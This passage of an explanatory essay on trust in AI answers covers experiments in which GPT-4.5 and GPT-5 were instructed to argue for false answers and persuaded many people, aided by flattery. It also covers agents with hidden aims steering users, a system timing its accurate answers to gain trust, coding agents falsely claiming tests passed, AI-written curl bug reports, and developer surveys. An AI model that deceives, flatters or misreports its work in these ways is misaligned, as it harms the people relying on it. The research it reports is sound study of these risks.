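Some of this reliance came from the adviser's skill at arguing. In the third experiment, half of the students saw a one-line hint giving the AI's answer instead of having a conversation with it. In the final round, where the hint was always false, it persuaded far fewer students than the conversation did. With feedback, 25% of the hint group switched if earlier hints had all been right and 6% if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

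The adviser's past accuracy had a similar effect whether it gave hints or held conversations, which suggests that students learned whether its answers were reliable. Conversations were more persuasive than hints whether or not the adviser was reliable. When students got no feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of them through conversation, three times as many as with a hint.

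The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and 263 American adults from an online research platform. Each had either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, and all of them saw the right answers. Over all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time if the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% if it was a human. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

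These human advisers were not experts. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them, and about half the time they had chosen a different answer themselves. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were arguing for the correct answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether people would believe a chatbot over a doctor or a lawyer.

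Being right earlier also helped an AI adviser more than a human one. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as more consistent, or that human advisers explained even the right answers badly.

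The researchers conclude that trust in chatbots tends to start high and then fall when people see errors. It is less clear whether a good record raises trust further. In one comparison in the fourth experiment, it raised trust from 74% to 90%, but another comparison was inconclusive.

The finding about the absence of feedback is limited to students and GPT-4.5, because everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers and were not supposed to look anything up. A tenant with a deposit at stake could check the law, though in the earlier experiment that allowed internet searches, people still did not search to check many of the wrong answers.

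The design also removed a clue that people might use in everyday life. In earlier studies that Jones and colleagues cite, people could judge advisers without feedback, partly by how confidently an adviser agreed with them. This works if people are usually right when an adviser agrees with them. Here, by design, half of the students' original answers to the questions they discussed were wrong, so agreement was little help in judging an adviser.

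### Mistake or intent

Even people who notice that an adviser is often wrong may not realise that it is misleading them. After the first experiment, students rated how likely it was that the adviser had made mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 out of 7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions. For the one that was right half the time, both were 4.9.

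The second explanation was right, since the model could answer the questions correctly when the researchers let it. Without feedback, students in the third experiment rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, but this did not make them rely on it less.

People who confuse the two can take the wrong precautions. For example, they might doubt a letting agency's assistant only about deposits, when the agency also stands to lose money on repairs.

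The conversations contained some clues to deception, but they were unreliable. The AI used mathematics less often when defending a false answer. It also conceded more often, and once it did, it hardly ever persuaded anyone. Such concessions may be disappearing, though. On the questions both models discussed, GPT-4.5 gave up its false position in 4.6% of conversations, while GPT-5 never did. Deceptive advisers may become harder to catch as models get better at following instructions.

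When the AI flattered a listener in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high as when it did not, after adjusting for how the listener had opened the conversation. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Explanations that support a falsehood

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving reasons makes a false verdict more convincing. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an honest or deceptive verdict from an AI and could revise their answer. One group saw only whether the AI called the headline true or false, and another also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

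A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation, which people often take as a sign that an answer is sound, increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that many people already leaned towards the truth, so an honest explanation had less room to change their minds.

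Readers did notice some bad arguments. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation did not logically support its verdict than when it did. For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference. Readers can check an argument's logic without outside information, but they can't detect a false premise by checking the logic alone.

Neither reasoning ability nor knowledge reliably protected people. Those who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone questions their first intuition, were not significantly better at resisting the deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading such explanations. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, subject expertise did not help either, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat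 harder to persuade.

The researchers chose the most relevant of GPT-3's explanations, so a typical one might have been less convincing. But current models argue far better than GPT-3 did.

In both studies, the researchers decided which false answers the AI would support. Other experiments give the AI a hidden aim, as a letting agency might. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), one study found that such agents could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without being told which tactics to use. Another study measured short-term changes in belief during everyday advice conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants learned about the AI's hidden incentive only when the researchers told them at the end of the session, which may not happen outside a laboratory.

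### When an error comes and how serious it is

Once people notice an error, its effect on trust depends on more than the system's error rate. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI's verdicts on 14 images. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. The AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, except in groups that saw no errors. The error was either serious or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point.

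Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious errors and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

A late, serious error clearly lowered trust only in the military setting, by about 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, no combination of timing and severity made a significant difference. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study could have missed modest effects. The evidence that timing and severity interact was weaker when the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors.

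Reacting more strongly to a serious error is reasonable because it does more harm, but reacting more strongly because of when an error occurs is harder to justify. One error in 14 is the same record whether the error comes first or last, unless the system is getting better or worse. Freel and colleagues warn that a system could benefit from people's sensitivity to timing by giving its accurate answers last, either by design or because training rewarded it for gaining trust.

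The study measured stated trust, and its participants could see each image for themselves. Deceptive answers are usually harder to spot, and the harm may appear only much later. A tenant who is given a false deadline and files too early might lose the filing fee weeks later, when the assistant could already have given dozens of good answers.

### Reliance after the value has gone

If people don't notice deception, it harms those who believe it. Suppose an assistant's falsehood rate rises from 2% to 30% because its operator starts to profit from misleading tenants. At the tenant's stakes, the value of following an answer falls from 0.90 to −0.50. The tenant should stop following the answers, since 30% is well above the threshold of 20%, but a tenant who sees no errors won't know to stop. Usage would stay high even though following an answer did the tenant harm on average.

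Unnoticed deception doesn't reduce people's reliance on honest systems. In the earlier example of ten developers, the honest ones lost out only because users knew the overall falsehood rate had risen. If nobody notices the rise, all ten keep their customers, and the deceiver's users bear the whole loss. Some of the loss shifts to honest developers only when people discover the deception but can't tell, or don't ask, who was responsible.

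Exposing deception is still better for users, because it lets them protect themselves and gives them a reason to learn which systems are reliable. Without exposure, a deceptive developer has little reason to stop.

### Where feedback comes from in everyday use

Birds and people often learn quickly whether a warning was true. A bird that bites a harmless mimic can taste the difference, and a family that shelters from a tornado usually knows by evening whether one came. Users also find out quickly that some AI answers are wrong. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, and a user directed to a shop that has closed finds the door locked.

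Many other answers are harder to judge. Jones and colleagues give three reasons why feedback may fail:

- It can come late, as with financial, dietary or career advice.
- It can be ambiguous. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and gets no interview can't tell whether the advice was bad.
- It may never come, as with many questions about history, politics or relationships.

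Feedback can also be incomplete. A program may run despite a serious fault, so a coding agent's false report that its tests passed may go unnoticed until somebody runs the tests again.

Deception makes this worse, because lies can be profitable in just the cases where people are unlikely to discover them. A customer who believes a false denial like those in the KnownLieBench study doesn't claim the refund, so they never learn that the claim would have succeeded. But a false promise of a refund becomes obvious when the money doesn't arrive. Users will therefore discover some kinds of lie far more often than others, and may conclude that the assistant is more honest than it is.

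The experiments also made learning unusually easy. Students who received feedback saw the right answer after every conversation, and most of the advisers were either always right or always wrong, whereas real systems fall in between. If a user checks four randomly chosen answers from a system with a falsehood rate of 12%, there is a 60% chance that all four will be true. The user would need about 18 checks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one falsehood. A user who learns the truth about one answer in twenty would need about 360 answers to reach 18 checks.

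One person could hardly track how often every assistant they use makes false statements, but auditors, journalists and researchers can do some of this tracking. Published falsehood rates help users only if they hear about them, know which system they are using, and ask it questions similar to those in the tests. People find out more reliably whether a claim is true when they have to test it before they can act on it, as software maintainers do when someone reports a security flaw.

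## AI-written security reports to the curl project

Curl is a free program that transfers data over networks, and its code runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations (*The pressure*, 2026). A flaw in curl can expose many devices, so the project asks outsiders to report any they find. In 2025, the vast majority of these reports turned out to be wrong, and AI had written or inspired many of them.

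A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit. In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities that the project confirms. By January 2026, according to Stenberg, curl had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the bounty and paid more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per vulnerability.

### Cheap to write and slow to refute

Finding a plausible flaw used to take skill and time. Now anyone can ask a language model for a security problem to report, at what Stenberg calls "almost zero cost". At curl's average reward, a report with a 1% chance of being right had an expected payout of $11.50.

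Checking a report takes far more work than writing one. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that every report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some members of the seven-person security team had only about three hours a week for curl.

The curl maintainers call worthless AI-generated text "slop". *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one slop report. The report names a function that doesn't exist, describes a crash that doesn't happen, and includes a made-up record of a debugging session. These details look like the evidence in a good report, so the team has to check them against the code.

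### How far the reports deteriorated

The table combines figures from several of Stenberg's posts.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 a week | About 15% |
| 2025 | 2 to 4 a week | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | Up to 1 a day or more | 15–16% |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day | No figure |

If each report takes 1.5 to 12 hours to check, the team spent 10 to 80 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports were real, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% were.

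Obvious slop explains only a small part of the fall in the confirmation rate. It made up about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025, and without it the rate would still have been only about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent many of the other reports, but that they hid it better. People may also have already found the easiest flaws during the bounty's first five years.

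The share of reports that were real fell mainly because wrong reports more than doubled, though real ones also became somewhat rarer. By Stenberg's comparisons, the project received 2 to 2.5 times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. For every 100 reports in 2024, about 15 were real and 85 were not. The corresponding 200 to 250 reports in 2025 included at most 10 to 12 real ones and at least 190 wrong ones.

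### Remedies that failed

In May 2025, the project began asking all reporters whether they had used AI, and warned that those who said yes should expect follow-up questions. It also started banning anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg added in his announcement, which Simon Willison reproduced, that the project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI's help.

These measures did not stop the AI-written reports. People could hide their use of AI, and those who were banned could open a new account. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation scores of people whose reports the curl team rejected, but newcomers had little reputation to lose. Stenberg wrote that the team wanted to require a minimum score, but HackerOne had no such setting. A minimum would also have excluded many honest people, since most of curl's reporters are submitting to the project for the first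 time.

Stenberg also tried public shaming and kept a list called *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*. According to It's FOSS, he considered ridicule one of the better ways to teach people not to report what they don't understand. But many reporters use pseudonyms, which protect them from most of the embarrassment.

Others suggested an entry fee, perhaps one that curl would refund for a proper report. In theory, with an average reward of $1,150, a refundable deposit of $12 would make a report with a 1% chance of success unprofitable. A researcher who is right half the time would lose an average of $6 per report in deposits but gain $575 in rewards. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and disputes would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

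Instead, curl stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026. This removed the incentive to send worthless reports, but it also ended rewards for honest researchers. Stenberg had acknowledged the previous summer that some skilled professionals might lose interest, much as honest sellers leave Akerlof's market.

### Mistakes, lies and unchecked claims

A false report involves both a model and a person who decides to submit its output, and only the person could collect the bounty. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg describes how a model gives its user a pleasing answer that turns out to be invented.

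In July 2025, Stenberg thought many reporters believed they were helping. By January 2026, he also saw bad faith in people who tried hard to present any finding as a critical vulnerability but rarely helped to fix it. A false report is an honest error if the person submitting it trusts the model, even though the same text would be deceptive from someone who knew it was false.

Many senders probably fall in between. They don't know whether the report is true, and they don't check because they lose nothing if it is wrong. If they produced the report only in the hope of a reward, it fits the definition of deception used here, even though they didn't know it was false.

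Ending the bounty was a rough test of how much the reward mattered, because people who reported only for the money should have stopped. The number of reports fell substantially in February. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and Stenberg wondered whether people hadn't found the new address yet. Curl returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub's system lacked features it needed. There was still no reward, but reports soon arrived faster than ever, and most were now good.

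### Good AI-assisted reports

Even in 2025, some AI-assisted reports were excellent. In August, three months after Stenberg complained that there had been none, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability that its AI agent seems to have found. In September, Joshua Rogers, a researcher the project had never dealt with, sent a list of more than two hundred possible problems, found mostly with the AI tool ZeroPath. The maintainers worked through the list within days and made about 50 fixes. Stenberg observed that "one AI is not necessarily like the other AI".

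By January 2026, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The maintainers were angry about slop, but they did not treat all AI findings alike. They checked findings against the code, which let them tell useful ones from useless ones.

Curl's experience was also unusual. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the four quarters before curl ended its bounty, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to the others stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of curl's problem, but the others also paid, so money alone can't explain the difference. Maintainers of other projects would have been too suspicious if they had assumed that 95% of their own reports were wrong, as curl's were.

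### Why the reports improved

In April 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, but the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, and more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. When someone asked online what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. Ending curl's bounty is unlikely to have improved reports to those projects, so the poll supports the view that better tools were the main cause. It also suggests that many of the earlier false claims were mistakes by the tools that their users had failed to check. Ending the bounty may still have discouraged some of the least honest reporters.

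The improvement has not ended the problem everywhere. Google paused product-vulnerability submissions to its open-source reward programme on October 1, 2026, according to a reference in *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), which also cites a news article linking the pause to a surge of AI spam.

Many people were also slow to notice that the reports had improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in October, in *ignore the slop*, that a sizeable portion of users still believed curl was suffering from invented reports, and that people kept advising the project to ignore anything made with AI. These people had heard about the false reports but had not checked the new ones. The maintainers noticed the improvement within weeks because they were still reading incoming reports.

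Ignoring AI reports would have been a serious mistake. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. In September, after using the company's new scanner, a researcher at Anthropic reported one that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023.

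### What stronger systems got wrong

Two scans with Anthropic's systems show what kind of mistake remained. The first, in May, used the model Mythos, and the second, in November, came from OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software. The table covers only the findings they classed as vulnerabilities, not the ordinary bugs they also found.

| Curl team's verdict | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
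|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or completely wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

The Mythos report had labeled all five of its findings "confirmed". By November the team had become stricter about what counted as a minor vulnerability, which lowered the second scan's score. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that one OSS Scanner finding had the problem backwards, and that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it reported.

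Of the findings that OSS Scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 89% were not vulnerabilities, but only 9% identified nothing wrong with the code. Someone who wants to improve the code should therefore take the findings seriously, but anyone deciding whether to issue a security warning needs a second opinion. Curl had volunteered for the scan and paid no reward, so nothing suggests that these errors were deceptive.

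An AI system's failure to find anything can also mislead. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more problems and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days, the security company Aisle found six more vulnerabilities with its own AI system. Fort works for Aisle, which sells this technology, but curl has credited the company with many discoveries. The high-severity flaw did not come to light until September 15. The empty results may have accurately reflected what each tool could find, but a reader who took them as proof that curl was safe would have been wrong.

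### Whether honest reporters lost attention or only money

Honest reporters still got the team's attention when false reports were at their worst. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, says that someone on the team replied to a new report within an hour on average, and that the team then took from hours to several days to assess it. This makes sense because a false report wastes at most a few days, but a missed vulnerability could harm millions of people. People who had used AI honestly had to answer extra questions, though.

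Security reporters could no longer earn a reward once the bounty ended. Six weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] March 13, 2026*, noted that none of them had questioned the lack of one. Researchers who report only for money would probably have gone elsewhere without complaining. But Rogers, whose AI-assisted reports had been very useful, thought ending the bounty was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

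Honest reporters lost the team's attention later, after most of the slop had gone. In May 2026, curl received 18 reports in one day, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] May 18, 2026*. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, and the team was exhausted, so throughout July it accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg ignored the one report that arrived by private email, and later called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

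Large numbers of reports began arriving again in the autumn. On October 26, the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the reported flaws.

The maintainers ran out of time because too many reports were at least partly true. This loss of attention differs from the harm that mimics can do to a defended species, because it did not come from maintainers disbelieving reports after seeing too many false ones.

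Elsewhere, distrust may play a larger role. *Copilot or Culprit?* studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that reports of problems discovered by AI receive less follow-up. This could be because people doubt such reports, because the reports are more complete and need less discussion, or because they concern less important bugs.

### Tests and proofs that replace trust

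In January 2026, Stenberg contrasted security reports with proposed changes to curl's code, which had caused the project much less trouble. Curl has thousands of automatic tests, so a computer can reject a change that breaks something before a person spends any time on it. The team doesn't need to know whether the author was careful, honest or human.

But a change can pass every test and still be unnecessary or hard to maintain, and only a person can judge that. By October, the number of AI-assisted changes was rising steeply and their quality was uneven. Some contributors sent long AI-generated explanations, and Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] October 24, 2026*, suspects that these contributors didn't understand their own changes. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

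In a guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for a short introduction in the reporter's own words, which shows whether they understand the flaw, and a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Writing a reproducer used to be hard work, but AI can now do it from a prompt or two, so including one no longer shows that the reporter made much effort. It is still useful because the team can run it and see what happens, whereas they can't learn much from a written account of a crash, which might be invented.

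Mathematics offers a stronger version of the same solution. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result implies that no method using a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers.

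Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. A mathematician therefore doesn't have to trust the AI to know whether the theorem is true. A proof that passed this check would be just as convincing even if 99% of AI-written proofs were wrong.

People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but they can do this by reading the definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. Curl's maintainers have a harder task. A reproducer can show that curl crashes, but no automatic test can settle whether the crash is a vulnerability. That depends on how people use curl and what an attacker could do. Most of OSS Scanner's mistakes were about this question.

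## Use of AI answers and stated trust in them, 2023 to 2026

Most people can't test an AI system's answers as thoroughly as curl's maintainers test bug reports. If deceptive answers have made people doubt honest ones, surveys of large groups might show trust in AI falling, and perhaps use falling after it. Use has risen every year since 2023. Trust fell among software developers between 2024 and 2025, though probably by less than the headlines suggested. The survey's wording changed in 2026, so it's impossible to tell whether trust has recovered.

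### Developers from 2023 to 2025

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has included questions about AI tools in its large annual survey since 2023. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) found that 43% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 31% distrusted it, about the same split as the year before. In 2025, 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. The share using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

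| Survey | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | Similar to 2024 | Similar to 2024 |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | New question | New question |

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives lower figures for trust, with a fall from 40% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. Waters (2026), in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*, gives both 29% and 33% for 2025. The lower figures probably count only people who answered "somewhat trust", who made up 40.3% of respondents in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025. Adding the roughly 3% who "highly trust" AI output gives 43% and 33%.

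Even the fall from 43% to 33% is misleading, because different groups answered the question each year. In 2024, 37,302 people answered it, very close to the number of respondents who already used AI tools, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only those users.

In 2025, people who didn't use AI must also have answered the question about trust. That year, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that 47.1% of respondents used AI daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% monthly, while 21.5% did not use it. Daily and weekly users who trusted AI therefore made up about 28% of all respondents. If only users had answered, those daily and weekly users alone would have brought the total share who trusted AI to 36%.

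Trust among users in 2025 was therefore between 36% and 42%, depending on how many of the monthly users trusted AI. It had fallen by about 1 to 7 points since 2024.

The rise in distrust is even harder to interpret. If every non-user distrusted AI in 2025, then 31% of users did, the same share as in 2024. That assumption is extreme, but if 70% of non-users distrusted it, then 39% of users did, and about half of the 15-point rise came from surveying non-users as well.

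Trust in AI among people learning to code appears to have dropped from 49% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. But only 73% of learners used AI tools in 2025. If nearly all of those who trusted AI were users, about half of users trusted it, as in 2024.

The fall in favourable views is also hard to interpret, because the 2024 and 2025 figures seem to cover different groups. According to Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, 88% of daily users and 64% of weekly users viewed AI tools favourably in 2025, compared with 60% of all respondents. The overall figure is so low that it must include people with no plans to use AI, whereas the number of answers in 2024 suggests that only people who used AI or planned to were asked that year. Among that narrower group, favourable views fell from 72% in 2024 to somewhere between 63% and 71% in 2025.

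### The new question in 2026

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports a huge recovery in trust, with more than 87% of respondents having some level of trust in AI output, compared with 31% a year earlier, but the two figures are not comparable because the questions differed. The earlier survey asked how much people trusted AI's accuracy, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", while the new one asked when they trust it.

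| When respondents trust AI output, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 1% |

The 87% is the sum of every answer in the table except the third from last and the last. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could easily choose "low-risk work tasks only" in 2026 and so count as trusting it without having changed their mind. There is no 2026 figure for the old question.

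Unlike the old answers, the new ones show when developers trust AI output. About half trust it when they can easily check it, and only 7% trust it even for important decisions. Developers who can check the output don't have to take the system's word for it. As in the tenant's case, checking can make even an unreliable source useful.

Favourable views rose from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, and unfavourable views rose from 20.4% to 21.5%. These small differences mean little because Stack Overflow had changed the answer labels (the milder positive one went from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable").

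The 83% figure for use, from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), isn't strictly comparable either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the survey question changed from whether people used AI tools in their "development process" to whether they use AI tools or agents in their role at work, with a list of kinds to tick. Other evidence also points to rising use. In a survey of almost 900 Stack Overflow users in February 2026, 58% used AI at work every day, up from 47% in the 2025 survey.

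### Where developers rely on AI

Developers seem to rely on AI most where they can catch its mistakes. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Testing usually catches mistakes in code that a developer knows well, while a mistake in a live system may reach customers before anyone catches it.

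The February survey found a similar habit among people using AI to learn. Only 1% used AI alone. Most also used technical documentation or other online resources, and 38% said lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI.

Checking AI answers helps to explain how use could rise while trust fell, but it takes up working time, and user counts don't measure that loss of value. In 2025, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time.

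### The public and chatbots

People who ask a chatbot about the news can't run tests on its answers, as programmers can with code. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, surveys news audiences in dozens of countries. Its Digital News Report 2026 found that 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 20% of people said they trusted chatbots' answers, compared with 44% of users.

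Experience with chatbots may explain that gap by making people trust them. Another possible reason is that people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them, and those who are disappointed stop. A single survey can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, rising use could bring in people with lower trust and reduce the average among users, even if nobody had become more suspicious.

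Trust also varies by brand. In the Reuters Institute's Generative AI and News report for 2025, which covered six countries, more people trusted ChatGPT than any of its rivals. Part of that lead must come from familiarity, since few people say they trust a product they have never used. A low score for a little-known chatbot may mean that people have no opinion of it.

The difference between popularity and approval is clearer among developers. In 2025, 81% had used OpenAI's GPT models and 43% had used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, yet Claude Sonnet was the most admired model. By 2026 the two companies had similar numbers of users, and slightly more respondents wanted to keep using Anthropic's models. So developers don't treat all AI as one product, though their opinion of one brand could still affect their opinion of others.

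### Other reasons for trust to change

Even a real fall in trust would not show that deception had caused it, partly because the mix of users has changed a great deal. Among developers who use AI daily, favourable views fell from 88% in 2025 to 71% in 2026, while views among all respondents barely moved. The change of labels may explain some of this, but new daily users could explain much of it. Suppose that 47 developers in 100 use AI daily and 88% of them like it. Another 15 then start using it daily, perhaps because their employers expect them to, and only 30% of them like it. Favourable views among daily users fall to 74%, although no one has changed their opinion.

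The survey's sample has also shrunk, from about 65,000 people in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and 64% of respondents in 2026 said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. Developers who have switched to asking an AI may be less likely to see the invitation, which would make the sample more sceptical of AI.

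Respondents' nationality also affects the overall trust figure. In 2025, 56% of Indian respondents trusted AI tools but only 22% of Germans did, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). If the Indian share of the sample had been ten percentage points larger and the German share ten points smaller, overall trust would have been more than three points higher.

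AI systems have also taken on harder work. In 2025, 31% of respondents used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. In a smaller survey in April 2026, 59% did. A false report from an agent that has edited a whole program can do far more damage than a bad suggestion for one line. That lowers the stopping threshold, so people may sensibly trust a system less even if it makes fewer false statements than its predecessor.

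Some people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to its truthfulness. In the 2024 survey, 79% of respondents chose misinformation as one of the ethical issues that mattered most, but 65% chose missing or incorrect credit for sources, 36% energy demand and 34% the replacement of jobs. Someone who is angry that a company trained its model on their work may well say in a survey that they don't trust the model's accuracy.

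News coverage could also affect trust, since people who have never caught an AI in a lie can still read about one. Developers' most common complaint is that answers are almost right, which fits honest errors at least as well as deception. Some of those errors may have been deceptive, such as a false claim to have run the tests, but the surveys don't separate deception from honest error.

Rising use does not show that deception has been harmless. People may keep following answers that have lost most of their value, especially if they never learn which ones were false. Use may also rise because the systems do more for people than they did a year ago.

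### A field experiment with newspaper readers

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who learns about the falsehoods. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) ran one with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a major German newspaper, and report it in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. They showed a random selection of the newspaper's readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones, then compared these readers with the rest using survey answers and records of what people went on to read.

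The exercise increased readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and reduced their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, by 0.1. The drop in trust was small. A randomly chosen reader who had done the exercise would report less trust than one who had not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the exercise had no effect.

Behaviour moved the other way, with daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rising by 2.5% in the days after the exercise. Five months later, the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of its subscribers in the group that had done the exercise, which cut the number who left by about a third. The last two figures imply that about 22 in every 1,000 subscribers in that group left, rather than about 33.

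Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a trustworthy source becomes more valuable relative to others as misinformation becomes more common. Readers may trust every source a little less and still have more reason to choose the one they trust most. A survey of stated trust would have suggested that the newspaper was doing worse, when readers were spending more time on it and continuing to pay for it.

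The same could happen to an AI provider with a good record. Suppose a tenant expects one assistant to be wrong 1% of the time and its rival 10%. Given what the tenant has at stake, the first assistant's answers are worth 0.95 each and the rival's 0.50. After news of deceptive chatbots, the tenant expects error rates of 3% and 18%, so the values fall to 0.85 and 0.10. The tenant trusts the better assistant less, but its lead over the rival has grown from 0.45 to 0.75.

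The comparison with a newspaper is limited because the Süddeutsche Zeitung offered journalism by people to readers who had learned to doubt images made with AI, while an honest AI provider belongs to the category under suspicion. In laboratory experiments, one AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of others. The honest provider's customers can also stop using AI altogether. If the tenant can call an advice line whose answers are worth 0.90, the better assistant was the best choice before the news but is second to the advice line after it.

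The readers also already knew the newspaper and could judge it on its record. The newspaper itself had warned them about the problem, which may have improved their opinion of it. A new AI company has neither advantage, nor does a company whose model runs unnamed in another firm's help chat. Such companies would share in the loss of trust without getting the extra customers.
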